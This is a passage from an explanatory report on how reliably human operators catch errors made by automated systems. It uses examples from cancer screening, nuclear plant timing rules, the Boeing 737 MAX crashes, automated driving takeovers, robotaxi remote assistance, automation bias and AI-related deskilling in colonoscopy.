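The tool's marks could not have influenced the readers who worked without it, but those readers still missed about 43% of the cancers that the tool had missed, more than four times their miss rate for the cancers it had marked. An analyst who used their overall miss rate of 32% would have overestimated their ability to catch the tool's errors, even in a set this difficult.

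Readers with the tool did even worse than readers without it, and the differences were statistically significant for both groups of cancers that the tool had missed. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of a mark reassured some readers. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays, but the effect remained without them. Among the remaining cancers with no marks at all, readers missed 67% with the tool and 46% without it.

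This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's surprising results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with the tool had also used it in the earlier trial, in which it missed about 30% of the cancers, and nobody warned them that it would now miss two-thirds. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the same cancers are hard for both readers and the tool to detect than it is of how much harm the tool does in a clinic.

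Data from the original trial support the finding that cancers difficult for readers are often difficult for the tool too. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, called a cancer difficult if at least half of the 50 readers missed it without the tool. Of the trial's 60 cancers, 45 were easy and 15 were difficult. The tool correctly marked 82% of the easy ones but only 27% of the difficult ones. Because the definition used only the readers' results, it did not guarantee that the tool would do worse on the difficult cancers.

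For most readers, the miss rates were about 10% on easy cancers and 71% on difficult ones. If the reader's and the tool's errors are independent within each class, the two would miss the same cancers about 14% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent across all the cancers. The exact figures are uncertain because these rates imply that the tool marked 41 cancers correctly, while another table in the same paper gives 45.

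The reanalysis also suggests why the trial found no average effect. The tool seemed to help the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases, raising the share of easy cancers they recalled by 1.6 percentage points. But when the six readers who were best at this used the tool, the share of difficult cancers they recalled was 14.5 points lower. Povyakalo and colleagues set the boundaries between these groups after looking at the data, and the second group had only six readers, so the size of the harm needs confirmation. They also caution that a newer version of the tool might have different effects.

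### Human reliability analysis

Few sites have data as detailed as the breast-screening trial's. Engineers often estimate a person's miss rate with human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating the chance that a person fails at a given task in given conditions, called the human error probability. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for HSE, Bell and Holroyd (2009) identified 35 potentially relevant methods and judged 17 of them possibly useful to inspectors of major hazards.

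One of the quickest is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams introduced in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. The analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a nominal error probability for good conditions. From a list of 38 error-producing conditions, such as inexperience or shortage of time, the analyst then picks those that apply. Each condition has a factor, *F*, which is the most it can multiply the error probability by. The analyst also judges what proportion of that full effect, *A*, is present. The estimate is

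nominal probability × [(*F*₁ − 1) × *A*₁ + 1] × [(*F*₂ − 1) × *A*₂ + 1] × …

with one bracket for each condition. If the product exceeds 1, the analyst treats failure as certain.

Suppose an analyst classes the waste operator's approval as a routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs little skill, which has a nominal error probability of 0.02. Shortage of time has a factor of 11, and the analyst judges that 0.4 of its full effect applies. The multiplier is therefore (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the estimated error probability is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. This matches the 10% average miss rate in the waste example.

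The result depends heavily on judgement. An analyst who rated the time pressure at 0.8, twice as strong, would get an estimate of 0.18. The choice of task type matters even more. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note from an oil and gas industry group, gives a nominal probability of 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill. Recognising a battery inside an unfamiliar object could fit that description, and with the original time pressure rating of 0.4 the estimate would be 0.8. An analyst could defend either task type for the same operator at the same screen, perhaps using one for easy items and the other for hard ones. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can get very different results for the same task.

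The factors have held up fairly well. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They left the factors for 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including the factor of about 11 for time pressure, and revised the other six. They also added a factor of up to four for distraction and one of 2.4 for time of day, comparing the worst time, around 3 a.m., with the best, around 4 p.m. For some of the unchanged factors, though, they had found no new evidence, and Williams was reviewing a method he had invented.

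### Estimates and observed errors

Barry Kirwan ran one of the best tests of these methods, which Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) describe in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*. Thirty analysts estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks, and Kirwan compared their estimates with known error rates, nearly all from real plants or simulators. Ten analysts used HEART, ten used the more detailed THERP, and ten used JHEDI, a nuclear industry method. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and no method clearly outperformed the others.

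A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety case. If an analyst estimates that the waste operator misses 10% of errors, the estimate would count as a success whether the true rate was 1% or 100%. More than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten. The analysts also judged poorly which of their own estimates were accurate. Kirwan's tasks left out actions where no rule or habit applies and people have to reason from their own knowledge, as an operator must when faced with an unfamiliar object.

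Other tests have produced similar or worse results. A comparison of HEART with US Army records of aircrew errors found that its estimates were within a factor of ten. In a simulated factory with 48 participants, people failed to stop a machine in time for maintenance in 2.9% of cases, and two methods estimated an overall rate of between 1.6% and 3.7%. But judges were poor at ranking the 12 versions of the task by difficulty.

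In a European exercise, several teams analysed the same nuclear plant tasks, and their estimates of human error rates often differed by several orders of magnitude. The organiser then asked the teams to estimate the rate of one precisely defined error, a failure to notice that part of a valve had not closed. The estimates moved closer together but still differed considerably, partly because teams using the same handbook took numbers from different tables. The exercise had no observed error rates, so nobody could tell which team was right.

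The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed a method called IDHEAS, partly to reduce such differences between analysts. Its error probabilities still come from estimates by a structured panel.

These methods can help compare two designs of the operator's screen or find the conditions that matter most. They are less suited to estimating *m*. Bell and Holroyd list as a drawback of HEART that it has no way to model dependency between errors. THERP and SPAR-H, a simpler method for nuclear plants, allow for dependency, but only between one human error and the next, for example when the same crew performs two tasks close together. An analyst who uses them for the waste cell must still check separately whether the operator struggles with the same items as the classifier. Thieme and colleagues report that participants in their earlier workshops saw this as a general gap, since many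 methods for autonomous systems do not model hardware, software and people together.

### The tenfold credit for an alarm

Engineers at process plants often use a conventional figure instead of a detailed estimate. In layer of protection analysis, they multiply the frequency of an unwanted event, such as a tank overfilling, by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. They usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten. If a tank would overfill once in ten years without the alarm, they assume that the operator's response reduces this to once in 100 years at best.

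The alarm is only useful if a whole sequence works. The sensor has to detect the high level, the alarm has to sound, the operator has to notice it, understand it and act in time, and the valve has to close. If the sensor and alarm together fail one time in 50, the operator one time in 20 and the valve one time in 50, the sequence fails about 9% of the time. That is much higher than the probabilities SPAR-H starts with for operator error alone. These are 0.001 for actions such as responding to an alarm and 0.01 for diagnosing a problem, before adjusting for stress, training and other conditions.

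Conditions are also likely to be worse than normal when the alarm sounds. The operator may be dealing with several alarms at once, and HEART already gives an error probability of 0.1 for a simple task under moderate time pressure. Since estimates of human error are often wrong by a large factor, a limit on the credit also prevents an optimistic analyst from using a very low estimate to justify leaving out a costly safeguard.

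The convention assumes that whatever caused the event has not also disabled the alarm or the operator. If the same sensor controls filling and triggers the alarm, a false low reading can cause the tank to overfill without setting off the alarm. An engineer should then give the operator no credit for preventing overfills from that cause.

An operator who checks a classifier has a harder task than one who answers an alarm, because the operator has to find an error among thousands of correct proposals with nothing to signal it. So the waste site cannot claim a tenfold reduction in risk simply because process plants do. In the worked example, the true reduction is about threefold, even though the operator's average miss rate of 10% appears to justify the conventional tenfold credit.

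### Testing people on the machine's own mistakes

The site can measure *m* more directly, but it must choose the right errors for the test. Suppose the engineers pick dangerous items at random, mislabel them and slip them into the operator's queue. If the labels don't affect the operator's judgment, the operator will miss about 10% of these items. This is the average miss rate again, because a random sample contains the usual proportion of easy items.

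The engineers should instead run realistic dummies through the classifier, keep the ones it mislabels, and show those to the operator with the classifier's own labels. At an error rate of 2%, about 5,000 dummies would yield 100 errors. If the operator missed 33 of them, the 95% range for *m* would be roughly 25% to 43%, narrow enough to rule out a tenfold reduction. The operator would also see the same screen and labels as in normal operation, so the result would include any influence the labels had.

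Such a test is practical for modest claims. By the 3/n bound, an operator who catches 30 classifier errors in a row has shown a miss rate below 10%, and producing those errors takes about 1,500 dummies. Showing the 0.5% miss rate needed to meet the site's limit would take 600 catches in a row and 30,000 dummies, as many as the engineers would need to show that an improved classifier meets the limit by itself. Adding a person as the only other safeguard does not make a very low rate of misplacements easier to prove.

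The test is more likely to underestimate the operator's miss rate than to overestimate it, and this bias is difficult to remove. In normal operation, the operator would see about two dangerous errors among 10,000 proposals a year, so a test with 100 errors at that frequency would need 500,000 proposals. A practical test therefore has to make errors much more common, and operators who know this may look harder than they would on an ordinary shift. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which readers' accuracy in a test with many cancers was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic.

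## Whether the person has time to act

An operator who recognises a battery one second after the robot has dropped it into the wrong drum has not prevented the error, so the miss rate *m* has to include errors that the person notices too late. Premise 4 requires the person to have the time, information and authority to act. Analysts can check whether the person has enough time by comparing two durations.

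The time available runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the point where harm is unavoidable. The time needed is how long the person takes to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it, plus how long the equipment takes to respond. A person counts as a safeguard only if the time available exceeds the time needed by a margin.

### Seconds and hours

Suppose the robot in the invented waste cell places items by itself while an operator watches with a stop button. The screen shows the chosen drum as the arm lifts an item, and the arm releases the item eight seconds later. In a second case, a damaged battery slowly warms up inside a drum, and a temperature alarm sounds six hours before the battery would ignite. The stages might take these times:

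| | Stopping the arm | Cooling the drum |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Understand | 2 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Decide | 0.5 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Act | 0.5 seconds | 90 minutes |
| Equipment responds | 0.5 seconds | 60 minutes |
| **Time needed** | 5 seconds | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| **Time available** | 8 seconds | 6 hours |
| **Margin** | 3 seconds | 2 hours 30 minutes |

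Both margins are easily lost. If only the picture of an item's underside shows the battery, and that picture reaches the screen four seconds after the arm lifts the item, the operator has only four of the five seconds needed. If the temperature alarm sounds at night and nobody hears it for three hours, the drum will not be cool until 25 minutes after the battery would have caught fire.

A margin based on a typical response also ignores slow ones. Suppose the operator's median response time is five seconds, and one response in 20 takes longer than 12 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 19% of responses will take more than eight seconds. An operator who recognised every battery would still be too late to stop nearly one in five. To reduce that to 1%, the arm would have to take about 17 seconds over each placement. This would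 add only about 26 hours to a year's work, so the site would probably struggle to argue that slowing the arm was not reasonably practicable.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a related distinction for staff who must operate equipment by hand during a fire. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* defines an action as feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and as reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

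A timed drill usually underestimates the time needed. In a real fire, the crew may run into smoke, a locked door or a stiff valve, and the person they need may be on the far side of the plant. The NRC therefore looks for extra time beyond the drill result. When the crew has several hours for a simple job, the NRC expects a short analysis to be enough. When they have tens of minutes at most for a complicated job, it accepts that a pass-or-fail comparison of the time needed with the time available may not be possible.

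### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear engineers avoid many of these close comparisons by designing plants that need no operator action at first. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, sets out this practice in its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases. After a fast-acting fault, safety systems should start automatically, and nobody should need to intervene for about 30 minutes. A plant might meet this principle with a tank that holds enough cooling water to last until the operators work out what has happened.

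ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, bases the half-hour figure on the idea that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without a full picture of the situation. The figure is a round number that does not come from measurements of how long operators take, and it makes designers provide large enough automatic systems.

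Under this guide, time is counted from when the control room shows that a safety system is needed. Suppose the operators need 20 minutes to diagnose a fault and 15 minutes to act, and the safety system must be running within 70 minutes. The safety case can't normally claim any operator action in the first 30 minutes, so the claimed action starts at 30 minutes and ends at 45, which is 25 minutes before the deadline. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the claimed action starts at 40 and ends at 55. The rule therefore adds a margin only when the diagnosis takes less than 30 minutes, and the analyst has to show that the remaining time covers the uncertainty in the estimates.

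The principle limits what a safety case may claim, though operators may still act during the half hour. They can start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is working correctly and still needed, as operators at Three Mile Island did with the pumps.

ONR allows exceptions. A safety case may credit a crane driver with a much faster response because the driver already has control of the load, faces only a few possible faults, and can make the crane safe by stopping it. The waste operator with a stop button also has only one simple action to take but, unlike the crane driver, gets no clear signal of an error, so the exception would be hard to justify.

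The American approach uses shorter times that depend on how often a fault is likely to occur. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), a standard known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, gives minimum intervals that designers should allow before they rely on an operator. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, list them:

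| Expected frequency of the fault, per reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 minutes |
| Between once in 10 and once in 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 minutes |

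A manipulation is a single step such as turning a switch. The values draw on simulator measurements from 1984 and are set at the 95% level, so they reflect slow crews rather than the average crew. Rare faults get more time, which makes sense because crews have less practice with them.

Lee and colleagues, who work for a South Korean nuclear engineering company, consider a flat 30 minutes too cautious for common faults. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling circuit. Safety analyses for several Korean reactors assume that operators respond to it after 30 minutes, but the NRC accepted 10 minutes for the American design those reactors are based on. The American designers had put the break in the middle class of the table, for which the standard would require at least 14 minutes.

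In 1995, the NRC's independent advisers opposed using the standard to decide which operator actions plants should automate, because they could not review its technical basis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) repeated the concern, although the committee agreed that the NRC could close the question on other grounds, such as better training and emergency procedures. The standard's current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), includes methods for calculating and validating the time limits for manual actions.

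Operators may fail much less often when they have more time to act. In a 1982 estimate described in the NRC's *Item B-17*, the regulator assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 actions in the stressful period soon after a fault, and once in 1,000 later. It assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, a tenth of the rate for operators with more time. The NRC made these assumptions for a cost comparison and acknowledged very large uncertainties.

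Plant owners sometimes replace an automatic action with a manual one. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at the Salem plant in New Jersey, where the owner assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence for the hardest case, in which a valve fails to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews' trials left it out.

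In its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR still expects a plant to maintain its critical safety functions for about half an hour without an operator's help. The draft now counts this time "from the fault" and allows exceptions if the operator of the site can justify them. The exceptions change little, since ONR's inspectors already consider such justifications. The starting point may matter more. If the control room learns of a fault five minutes after it begins, the operators have a full 30 minutes from then under the 2024 guide, but only 25 under a literal reading of the draft. European regulators already count from the initiating event. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expects the final version in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

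### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers often can't give pilots half an hour to respond, so they have to assume that pilots will act quickly. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when designers test that assumption under conditions that are too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traces how Boeing reached its assumption and how three crews responded.

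Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a single sensor's reading of the angle of attack was too high. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later. To stop MCAS for good, they had to move two cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor, and they then had to adjust the tail by hand.

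Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allowed this assumption. As with the controllability score for cars, the expected human response lowered the severity rating, which determined how strict the equipment requirements would be.

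Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the tail at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column get heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could set off MCAS. The pilots therefore did not feel the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, or see messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

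On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, one faulty sensor triggered the stick shaker as the aircraft took off from Jakarta. After the crew retracted the flaps, the same sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, then retracted them. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded each time but did not fully counter the last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

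These pilots reacted within seconds each time, and they had several minutes in which the cutout switches could have stopped MCAS. But they had not diagnosed the problem, and the repeated struggle with the controls and the false warnings probably left them little capacity to do so. A designer who measures only how fast a pilot pulls back on the column will miss the slower step of working out what is wrong.

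On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. They too went through several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the switches to cutout, moved them back, saw the problem return, and cut the motor off again. Someone who knew only about this flight might have concluded that pilots were an adequate safeguard, although even this crew responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

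In November 2018 the FAA ordered a fuller procedure, which told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew discussed the switches after the second activation, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the tail was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the data suggest that the switches were back in their normal position. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died. A written procedure had been enough for the Qantas sensor fault, but the 737 MAX crew also had to reverse the tail movement that MCAS had already made.

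The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers examine every warning a fault could produce before assuming that pilots will respond immediately and correctly, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing such assumptions. The report relied on preliminary findings, and the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in an NTSB statement that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. It therefore doesn't settle how a better-trained crew would have done, but it shows that Boeing had no evidence about pilots in the situation these crews faced.

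### Drivers who have to take back control

A driver who must take over from an automated car has much less training than an airline pilot and may have only a few seconds to act. In a typical experiment, people sit in a driving simulator, often using a phone or doing another task, while the simulated car drives itself. The car sounds a warning seconds before it reaches an obstacle or the limit of the conditions it can handle, and the researchers time how long each driver takes to steer, brake or switch off the automation.

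Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that kept their eyes off the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if the warning used sound or vibration, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. That last effect is a problem for designers, because a driver on a real road may go months before facing a first takeover. Studies with longer average times also tended to have a wider spread of times.

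A short average takeover time can mislead because drivers hurry when they have little warning. An experiment with a tight deadline will record quick takeovers, but they may be poor ones. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds. The drivers with less warning reacted sooner but generally drove worse afterwards. Taking hold of the wheel is therefore weak evidence that a driver has understood the situation.

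In an experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car at 70 miles an hour whenever they felt ready, with no emergency or deadline. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, in which the car would have travelled between about 60 and 800 metres. A ten-second warning, or about 310 metres of road, would have been ample for the fastest driver but far too short for the slowest.

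Drivers in a simulator know they are in no danger and are being watched, so response times measured there may not exactly match those on a motorway. Car makers still can't design for the average driver, because slow drivers are the most likely to crash. The car needs a way to slow down or stop safely if the driver doesn't respond, which makes the driver's response more a convenience than a safeguard.

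### Remote help for driverless cars

Robotaxi companies mostly no longer rely on a person to take over quickly. The car handles urgent events itself, such as braking for a pedestrian, and gets help from a remote worker with slower problems, such as getting past a blocked lane. In Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo says that the automated driving system contacts these workers, who do not watch the cars for moments to intervene. This gives the worker a clear sign that the car needs help, and avoids relying on someone to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

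Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, far too many for one person to supervise continuously, though the assistants may be able to handle occasional questions. If each question took a minute, 70 assistants could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car.

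Network delay matters less under this arrangement than it would if the workers steered. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers nearly seven metres in half a second, so a remote driver with that much delay would be reacting to an old picture. If the car has already stopped, the same delay only makes it wait half a second longer.

Outsiders can't check how well the arrangement works, because the companies withhold the most important figure, which is how often remote workers intervene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026) reports that none of the seven American companies in its inquiry, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, would disclose it. Axios reports that network delays varied between companies, and that each seemed to be deciding for itself how much delay was safe. Waymo was the only one with staff overseas, and many of its remote workers had no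 US driving licence, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication. A worker unfamiliar with American roads might take longer to understand a question, but nobody outside the company can tell without response times or error rates.

Average staffing levels are also a poor guide to how long cars would wait when many need help for the same reason. If 600 cars requested help at the same moment, and each request took one of the 70 workers a minute, the last car would wait about eight minutes. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays. A stationary car could safely wait for an answer until it was in the way of other traffic.

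## Whether the person notices the machine's mistake

An operator with plenty of time can still let a wrong placement through. Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to expect this in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, which argued that automation tends to leave people with the tasks they do worst.

Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can automate only the work they know how to specify. The operators keep the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens. Automation makes both tasks harder, because a machine that rarely fails gives the operator almost nothing to see, and taking over requires skills the operator no longer uses. Experienced operators can bring a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. After years of watching,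 an experienced operator may perform like a beginner when a malfunction requires better-than-average skill.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that their employer installed because it makes better decisions than they do. She called this "an impossible task" because, if the computer weighs more factors than a person can and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

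That claim is too strong for the invented waste cell, where someone who knows radiation meters can reject the label "plastic" without knowing how the classifier works. Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and industry experience and did not measure how many errors operators miss, but later experiments did.

### Four causes of a missed error

An operator may miss a machine's error because their attention has faded, or because they trust the machine and accept its answer without judging it. An operator who tries to judge the answer may have lost the skill to do so, or the error may look right even to an expert. Separating these causes is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a second camera does not help an operator who has stopped paying attention.

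In the waste cell, the share of the classifier's errors that the operator misses, *m*, can be broken down as

*m* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × [*t* + (1 − *t*) × *s*]

Here *a* is the chance that the operator is not paying attention, *t* is the chance that an attentive operator accepts the label without judging the item, and *s* is the chance that an operator who judges the item gets it wrong. Lost skill and misleading items both raise *s*. The formula assumes that lapses of attention are no more common on hard items than on easy ones.

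Suppose *a* is 10%, *t* is 20% and *s* is 32.5%. The value for *s* comes from the earlier example, in which a person who judged every item without seeing the classifier's label missed 32.5% of its errors. With these values, the operator misses about 51% of the errors, so roughly one of the two dangerous misplacements a year gets through. The table shows the effect of changing one cause at a time, again with invented numbers.

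| | *a* | *t* | *s* | Errors a year that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 32.5% | 1.03 |
| No lapses of attention | 0% | 20% | 32.5% | 0.92 |
| No acceptance on trust | 10% | 0% | 32.5% | 0.79 |
| Second camera | 10% | 20% | 13.25% | 0.75 |
| All three improvements | 0% | 0% | 13.25% | 0.27 |
| Skill fades, with no improvements | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1.28 |

Each improvement alone cuts the errors by less than a third. All three together cut them by about three-quarters, which still leaves them at more than 20 times the site's limit.

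### Attention that fades

Psychologists have studied attention during long watches since at least the 1940s. Citing this research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, but somebody must then notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

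The operator at the waste site could avoid a long watch. At 10,000 placements a year, the operator has about 40 to check each working day. If the robot set items aside until someone approved them, the operator could check a day's items in one ten-minute session, at 15 seconds each. The operator would still see a dangerous error only about every six months, though, and might stop expecting any.

A driver who supervises an automated car has to make decisions as they arise. Thieme and colleagues, citing the NTSB's investigation, report that in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the car detected the pedestrian only 5.6 seconds before it hit her, failed to predict her path correctly, and did not slow down. The design relied on the driver to take control, but the driver was looking at a phone. The Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled, so the car had no other safeguard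 to stop it.

An alert driver might have been able to brake or steer in 5.6 seconds, but someone looking up from a phone first has to work out what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running.

The phone may be only part of the explanation for the crash. Watching a car drive itself correctly for hours gives a driver little reason to keep looking at the road. Thieme and colleagues list long monitoring times and excessive trust among the factors that can delay an operator's response. The crash shows how much a company relies on its drivers' attention when it has removed the other safeguards, although a single case can't establish how often drivers stop watching. Telling them to watch may not be enough, so such a company needs to check whether they are watching.

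### Trust in the machine

An attentive person may still leave the judging to the machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft in eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

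Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
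| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance, which is a good reason to have one. But the students with the aid were nearly 14 times as likely to miss an event when the aid was silent. A manager who looked only at overall scores would not see that the students were a poor safeguard against the aid's errors.

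The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain the result. Even so, they seem to have left much of the watching to it. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors, and those who thought it often gave bad advice made fewer. These are correlations, so they don't establish what caused the errors.

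The students had no flying experience and nothing at stake, but professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

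Pilots can also misremember such events. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An accident investigator who asks the waste operator whether they checked the picture of an item's underside may therefore get an honest but false answer.

### Skill that fades

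Doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists did the examinations in both periods, and each had already done more than 2,000.

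Before the tool arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than the tool may have caused the fall. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the tool. The patients may have had different problems, or the endoscopists may have been more rushed. A record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel might have helped to settle this, but Budzyń and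 colleagues did not have one.

Two other results make the fall harder to interpret. In the second period, the detection rate with the tool was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates. The endoscopists also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have been missing mainly the less serious ones.

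"Loss of skill" may be the wrong name for the effect, even if the tool did cause it. The endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they had become less motivated and less focused when working without help. If so, the remedy would be more to restore their attention than to retrain them.

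A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI tool. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

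| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may disappear once the tool is gone.

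The trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss, however. The 95% range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is currently mixed and much weaker than the evidence that people rely too much on a machine in front of them.

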